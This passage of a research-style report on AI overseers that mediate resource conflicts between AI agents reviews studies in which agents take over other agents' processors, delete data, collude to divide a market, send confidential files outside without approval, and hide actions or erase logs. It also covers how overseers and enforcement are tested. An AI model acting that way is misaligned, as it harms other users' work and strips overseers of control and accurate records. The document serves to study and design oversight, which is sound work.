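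Choosing a different model might also make the overseer harder to persuade. In Meta's study, three models acted as persuaders, and each changed a larger share of verdicts by models from its own company than by other companies' models (62% against 47% for Claude 4.6 Opus, 72% against 62% for GPT-5.4, and 55% against 36% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning). But some of the same-company models were easy to persuade in general, so the shared company may not be the cause. An operator shouldn't pick a weak model merely because it is unrelated to A and B.

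The reward may be the hardest safeguard to get right, because an overseer has to be judged by some measure. Hale, Kim and colleagues gave human mediators two kinds of bonus. In one study, the bonus encouraged mediators to get both sides to a resolution, the incentive Kydd warns about. In the other, it rewarded good judgment about when help was needed. Mediators read past disputes one message at a time and earned 50 cents for stepping into one that had ended without a deal or staying out of one that had ended with a deal.

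An operator can't simply copy the second bonus in live disputes. If the overseer predicts that B will fight, and A makes a concession that prevents it, the prediction looks wrong even though the warning worked. The operator could instead have the overseer write sealed predictions for disputes it stays out of, and score those. An overseer that regularly exaggerates would predict more fights than occur.

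## Testing the overseer and handing over to enforcement

An overseer can be honest and even-handed without changing what agents A and B do. To find out whether it helps, an operator has to stage the same conflicts with and without it. The operator should also test an overseer that can enforce its decisions, because persuasion that prevents some harm may still be the wrong choice if enforcement would prevent much more. Researchers don't yet seem to have compared all three conditions with AI agents that clash over a resource, though several experiments cover parts of the comparison.

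### A trial with three arms

The trial would put the same conflicts through three conditions, which experimenters call arms:

1. No third party: A and B can message each other, and nobody else is present.
2. Persuasion: an overseer can also read the logs, speak to both agents and make offers.
3. Enforcement: the overseer can do all of that, and can also block commands, pause programs and take away logins.

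A and B should be able to message each other in every arm, because otherwise the experimenter might credit the overseer with settlements that the agents could have reached alone. The enforcing overseer should send the same kinds of messages as the persuading one, so that enforcement power is the only difference. A fourth arm could give B only a written request to respect running jobs, to test whether an active overseer achieves more than a fixed notice. Opt-in mediators, which made agents far more cooperative in earlier tests, would need their own arm because they act for the agents.

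*ClashBench* already has suitable conflicts and automatic tests of both tasks. The experimenter would have to replace the incumbent programs with agents that can answer a message. An idle processor should be available in some conflicts but not others, since the overseer can redirect B only when there is one. If a run's set-up fails, the experimenter should discard the run, as Xie and colleagues did, instead of counting it as peaceful.

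It also helps to run the arm without a third party twice and check that the trial finds no difference between the two runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check that compares two samples from the same model.

### What to count

The main outcome should be the takeover rate. But an overseer could reduce takeovers to zero by keeping B from ever starting or by sending it to attack somebody else, so the trial also needs other measures.

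| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Both tasks complete | B's result passes its test and A's service passes its health check |
| Harm to the target | Hours of work and number of user requests that A loses |
| Renewed attacks | B acts against A again within a day |
| Shifted attacks | B damages another program or another machine |
| Needless interventions | The overseer steps in where A and B do equally well without a third party |
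| Cost | Delay to both tasks, the overseer's computing, and the time people spend helping |

To measure needless interventions, the experimenter has to include conflicts that end well without help. In 65 of the 268 *ClashBench* cases, no run under standard instructions ended in a takeover. These cases can show whether an overseer interrupts agents for no reason, though not whether it prevents takeovers.

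### How many runs the trial needs

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a fall in takeovers from 44.5%, the rate in *ClashBench*, to 35%. By the usual standards, the trial should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size. If p₁ and p₂ are the two takeover rates, the number of independent runs needed in each arm is about:

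n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% two-sided test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With these rates, n is 7.85 × (0.247 + 0.228) / 0.095², or about 410. Smaller effects need far more runs because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

| Takeover rate with the overseer | Independent runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 25% | 90 |
| 35% | 410 |
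| 38.65%, the fall that a one-sentence request achieved | 1,110 |

A trial with several arms is also more likely to find a difference by chance. If the experimenter makes two main comparisons and splits the 5% significance threshold between them, the required sample size rises from 410 to about 500. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every pairwise comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

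Small trials can easily miss a useful effect. Hale and Gratch found that the share of disputes that failed was about seven percentage points lower with an AI mediator than without one. If that difference is real, a trial would need about 820 disputes per arm to detect it reliably. Their trial had 50 to 59 per arm, which gave it about an 11% chance of detecting the difference.

For the same reason, the experimenter can't conclude that persuasion works as well as enforcement just because the difference between them isn't statistically significant. They need to decide in advance how much worse persuasion could be and still count as good enough. If both arms really have a takeover rate of 35%, they need about 1,430 runs per arm to rule out that persuasion is more than five percentage points worse.

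### Why repeated runs of one case count for less

*ClashBench* has only 268 cases, so 410 runs per arm would require repeating some of them. An agent that deletes a lock file in one run will probably delete it in the next, so ten runs of that case would provide little information about how agents treat other resources.

The published figures give a rough estimate of how similar such runs are. In 17.9% of comparisons, changing only the harness changed whether an agent interfered. Agents interfered in 57.1% of all runs, so two unrelated runs would differ 49% of the time (2 × 0.571 × 0.429). The lower observed rate of 17.9% implies a correlation of about 0.6. The correlation for takeovers may be different.

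If each case runs m times and runs of the same case have correlation ρ, N total runs are equivalent to only N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. With ρ = 0.6, running 41 cases ten times each gives 410 runs, equivalent to 410/6.4, or about 64, independent runs. Running all 268 cases ten times each gives 2,680 runs, equivalent to about 419. More repeats would add little, because runs of 268 cases can never be equivalent to more than 268/0.6, or about 447, independent runs.

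Researchers often ignore this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the margin of error on one reading test tripled after accounting for groups of questions about the same passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. A standard error that is half its proper size makes a trial look four times as large as it is.

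The experimenter can recover much of the loss by putting every case through every arm and comparing the arms case by case, as Miller recommends. A case that tempts nearly every agent then does so in every arm, so it no longer distorts the comparison. Suppose 60% of the variation comes from differences between cases. With one run per case in each arm, the trial needs about 190 cases if the takeover rates in two arms have a correlation of 0.9 across cases, and about 290 if the correlation is 0.5.

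After the trial, the operator can test the overseer on a live server by switching it off on randomly chosen days, much as researchers removed the policing macaques. Clashes on the same day may share a cause, such as a full disk, so the operator should treat each day, rather than each clash, as one observation.

### Fines in a simulated market

The clearest comparison of written principles with enforcement among AI agents comes from a simulated market. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language models run two competing firms that sold the same two goods. Each round, the firms chose how much of each good to produce, and a larger total supply lowered the price. The firms could raise their profits at customers' expense if each specialised in one good and left the other to its rival.

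The researchers tested six combinations of three models, using each model alone and in mixed pairs, and ran each combination 15 times under each of three regimes. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, the firms received written instructions not to collude or divide the market. In the third, a program checked for signs of market division and issued a public warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round. It could also suspend a firm. Firms that went back to competing could earn credits against their fines.

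| | No rules | Written principles | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

Written principles made little difference on average, and two firms running on GPT-5 Mini colluded more with them than without. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations. If the 90 runs per regime were independent, the probability of such a large fall in average collusion by chance would be about 5 in a quadrillion. But runs of the same combination resemble each other, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also treated each combination as a single observation. This raises the probability to 2 in 64, or 3%, the same as the probability that six coin tosses all land on the same side.

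The enforcement program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It also sent the firms an updated notice every round with their status and how to recover it, whereas the written principles never changed, so some of the improvement may come from timely messages. The program looked for the same signs of market division that the researchers used to score collusion, so the firms may partly have learned to avoid those signs.

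### A written rule that worked

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports a very different result with written rules. In the experiment, part of a research programme called POLIS, an agent had a confidential file and a task that required a specialist. The agent could use a specialist in its own organisation or a better one elsewhere, but it usually needed approval to send the file outside. The study ran 96 scenarios on each of four models, for a total of 384 runs under each regime.

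| Regime | Runs with a violation | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 12.0% | 86.5% |
| Short written rule | 7.0% | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0% | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 1.8% | 93.5% |
| Guard that checks the file's current permission | 5.7% | 93.2% |
| Guard that checks the original permission and any approval | 0% | 95.6% |

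Under the detailed rule, a file stays restricted even after it is translated, summarised or relabelled. One of the guards, a program that could block the agent's actions, relied on a permission that such changes could alter. All 22 of its failures happened in scenarios with this weakness. Any program that enforces decisions on a server should therefore check ownership records that B can't edit.

Two regimes had no violations. Under the detailed rule, no agent attempted one. Under the other, the guard that checked the original permission blocked attempts in 51 runs, and in 44 of those the agent then finished its task properly. Enforcement therefore doesn't have to stop an agent from finishing its task, as long as the agent can try another route after a block. Zero violations in 384 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

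Written rules may have done better here because agents gave up little by obeying them. Getting approval lowered the outside specialist's value only from 10 points to 9, while the firms in the market gave up profit round after round by competing. The detailed rule also excluded specific excuses and named an alternative, whereas the one-sentence request in *ClashBench*, which prevented few takeovers, did neither. An overseer's messages will probably work best if they specify exactly what would do harm and offer B a way to avoid it without losing much.

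### Third parties who could punish people

*Communication and Conflict Management* (Eisenkopf, 2015) used an experiment with 273 people at the University of Konstanz to compare third parties with and without the power to punish. Two players received 1,000 points each per round and could spend any number of them fighting for a prize. A player who spent 60% of the total had a 60% chance of winning. For every four points the players spent, a third person lost one point.

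The players fought for 10 rounds without talking. In the next 15 rounds, some pairs could chat with each other, some could also chat with the third person, and some faced a third person who could take points from them. They then fought for 25 more rounds without talking. Each round had its own prize in half of the experiment, while in the other half a single large prize went to the winner of one randomly chosen round. The table combines both halves and counts a conflict as settled if the players spent no more than one point on average.

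| | Settled by the end of the talks | Settled at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No talking | 7% | 7% |
| The two players talk | 81% | 52% |
| A third party joins the talks | 93% | 61% |
| A third party joins and can punish | 85% | 67% |

Talking made a large difference, but neither the third party nor the power to punish added anything significant. About 10% of the third parties with that power threatened to use it, and punishment occurred in only four conflicts. With 27 or 28 pairs in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect a rise from 60% to about 91%, but not a much smaller one, so it doesn't establish that punishment is useless. Eisenkopf cites an earlier experiment on a shared resource in which talking and third-party punishment worked best together.

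AI agents may benefit less than people from communication alone. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) reports that people who shared a resource in Elinor Ostrom's experiments achieved 37% of the possible benefit without communication, and 97% to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and sanction each other. In a replication with language models, agents achieved 100% with agreements and sanctions but did badly when they could only communicate.

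### Active mediators and fixed rules

These experiments suggest that appeals are unreliable when agents gain every time they break a rule. But the appeals were fixed texts, so the experiments don't test an overseer that can respond to a particular conflict by finding B an idle processor, asking A in private how much memory it could spare, or arranging a payment. In the market experiment, the two firms were also cooperating against their customers, who took no part. In the POLIS experiment with the confidential file, only one agent made any decisions.

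The largest test of active mediators among AI disputants, *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026), did not test enforcement. It ran eight AI mediators on 40 disputes under 15 conditions each and compared every run with an unmediated one. It measured how much each mediator reduced the disagreement that remained without one. For example, if agreement reaches 0.4 out of 1 without a mediator and 0.6 with one, the mediator has removed a third of the remaining disagreement. The best mediator removed 34.4% on average and the worst 15.7%.

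Stepping in quickly was not enough for a mediator to succeed. The two mediators that reacted fastest when agreement fell were among the three least successful overall, and one of them left the parties in commercial disputes slightly further apart than they would have been without it. All eight mediators did much worse when the parties were competing.

Yun and colleagues kept only disputes that had failed three times without a mediator, so their results don't apply to disputes that might have settled unaided. The mediators could only talk, and an agent that agrees to a settlement in a simulated negotiation might still interfere with another agent's program. Even so, judging by these figures, operators should probably expect an overseer that can only talk to fail often, and should decide in advance what happens when it does.

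### When to hand over

The overseer should pass a conflict to someone with authority if irreversible harm is near. Suppose B is about to delete the only copy of A's data, which A's owner values at 200 hours of work, and the overseer has an 80% chance of talking B out of it. Relying on persuasion then loses 40 hours of work on average, while an unnecessary call to the operator might waste one hour. If B is only about to close a program that can restart within ten minutes, the average loss is at most two minutes, so the overseer can try persuasion first. When a call is needed, the overseer has to make it while the operator can still act, usually when B is planning the deletion, before it issues the command.

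The third party should also hand over to enforcement if an agent has refused two offers and is about to harm the other agent's work anyway. One refusal may just mean that the offer was bad. Suppose that half of all agents accept any reasonable offer 70% of the time and the other half never accept one. Another offer then has a 16% chance of success after one refusal and a 6% chance after two, and every further attempt gives the agent more time to act. The second offer should answer the objection that the agent raised. If it is only more generous, agents will learn to refuse the first.

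Publishing the number could also encourage agents to use up their refusals. In another POLIS experiment, agents shared 100 units of computing, and none could get credit for requesting more than 30. When Abdullah X told them about this limit, more agents that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30. Among agents instructed to maximise everyone's benefit, the number doing this rose from 2 to 16 out of 256. The effect was small, but an operator should check whether agents start routinely refusing first offers.

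The third reason to hand over is that an agent hides what it did. Persuasion depends on owners and agents learning what happened. An omission can be an oversight, so the overseer should first show B the relevant log entries and ask it to correct its report. If B denies what the logs record, leaves it out again or tries to erase the logs, the overseer can no longer rely on B's promises either.

### Who takes over

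Leaving the decision to the user, as Xie and colleagues recommend, works if A and B have the same user. If they don't, B's user has no right to give away A's processor. Who should receive the case therefore depends on whether the agents share a user.

| Situation | Who receives the case | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A and B have the same owner | That owner | Choose which job runs |
| They have different owners, and there is time to talk | Both owners, then an arbitrator they chose in advance | Agree on a solution or accept a ruling |
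| Serious harm is minutes away | The operator of the machine | Stop the harmful command until the owners answer |
| An agent has hidden what it did | Its owner and the owner of the work it harmed | Correct the record and restrict the agent |

This only works if every agent has an identifiable owner. AgentCity, a system Ruan and Zhang propose for agents with different owners, traces each agent to a responsible person and has people judge disputes. Automatic freezes can halt suspicious work if nobody responds. On a server, a separate program could do something similar by holding B's command for 15 minutes, then either reaching a person or releasing the command.

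The overseer should not hold enforcement power. Agent A is less likely to admit how much memory it could spare if the overseer might later rule against it, and mediators with the power to decide tend to press the parties harder. The overseer should send whoever takes over a short account of what is at risk and by when, and which offers each side has refused, along with the supporting log entries. It should leave out anything it learned in confidence, unless it had warned the agents that it would have to pass that information on.

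### What the possibility of a hand-over changes

An overseer that tells B "accept this offer or I will call the operator" is threatening it, even if somebody else would carry out the threat. The overseer can avoid this by calling the operator only if B goes on to endanger A's work, not because B refused an offer. B can then turn down every offer and wait without consequence.

The overseer then remains non-coercive, but the arrangement around it is coercive, because B knows that someone can stop B. This also changes the bargaining. Suppose A and B want the same ten hours on a processor, and the overseer proposes five each. If B thinks there is a 70% chance that an arbitrator would give it all ten hours, it expects seven hours from a ruling and has a reason to refuse. But if a ruling takes three of those hours, during which neither can use the processor, only seven are left to award. B then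 expects 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 hours and does better to accept. Slow rulings therefore encourage agents to settle, though they are dangerous when harm is imminent.

The effect also depends on who would enforce. Kukreja (2020), in *Recent Study Shows Why Unbiased Third-Party Intervention Is Effective*, summarises an experiment in Mali by William Nomikos, in which people decided how much money to send to a partner from another ethnic group. Some were told that a patrol would fine partners who gave too little. They sent more if the patrol came from the United Nations, but not if it came from France. Kukreja suggests that people saw the United Nations as less biased. Agents, or their owners, may similarly give little weight to a hand-over if the person who receives it works for one side.

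A trial has to separate the overseer's influence from the effect of the operator's power. The experimenter can randomly split the persuasion arm so that agents know a hand-over is possible in half of the runs, while no hand-over is possible in the other half. The runs without a possible hand-over should use only test data, since nobody will step in to protect it. Runs with a hand-over should still count towards the persuasion arm, or the overseer could improve its record by handing over every difficult case. If takeovers fall only when a hand-over is possible, the agents are probably responding more to the operator's power than to anything the overseer tells them.
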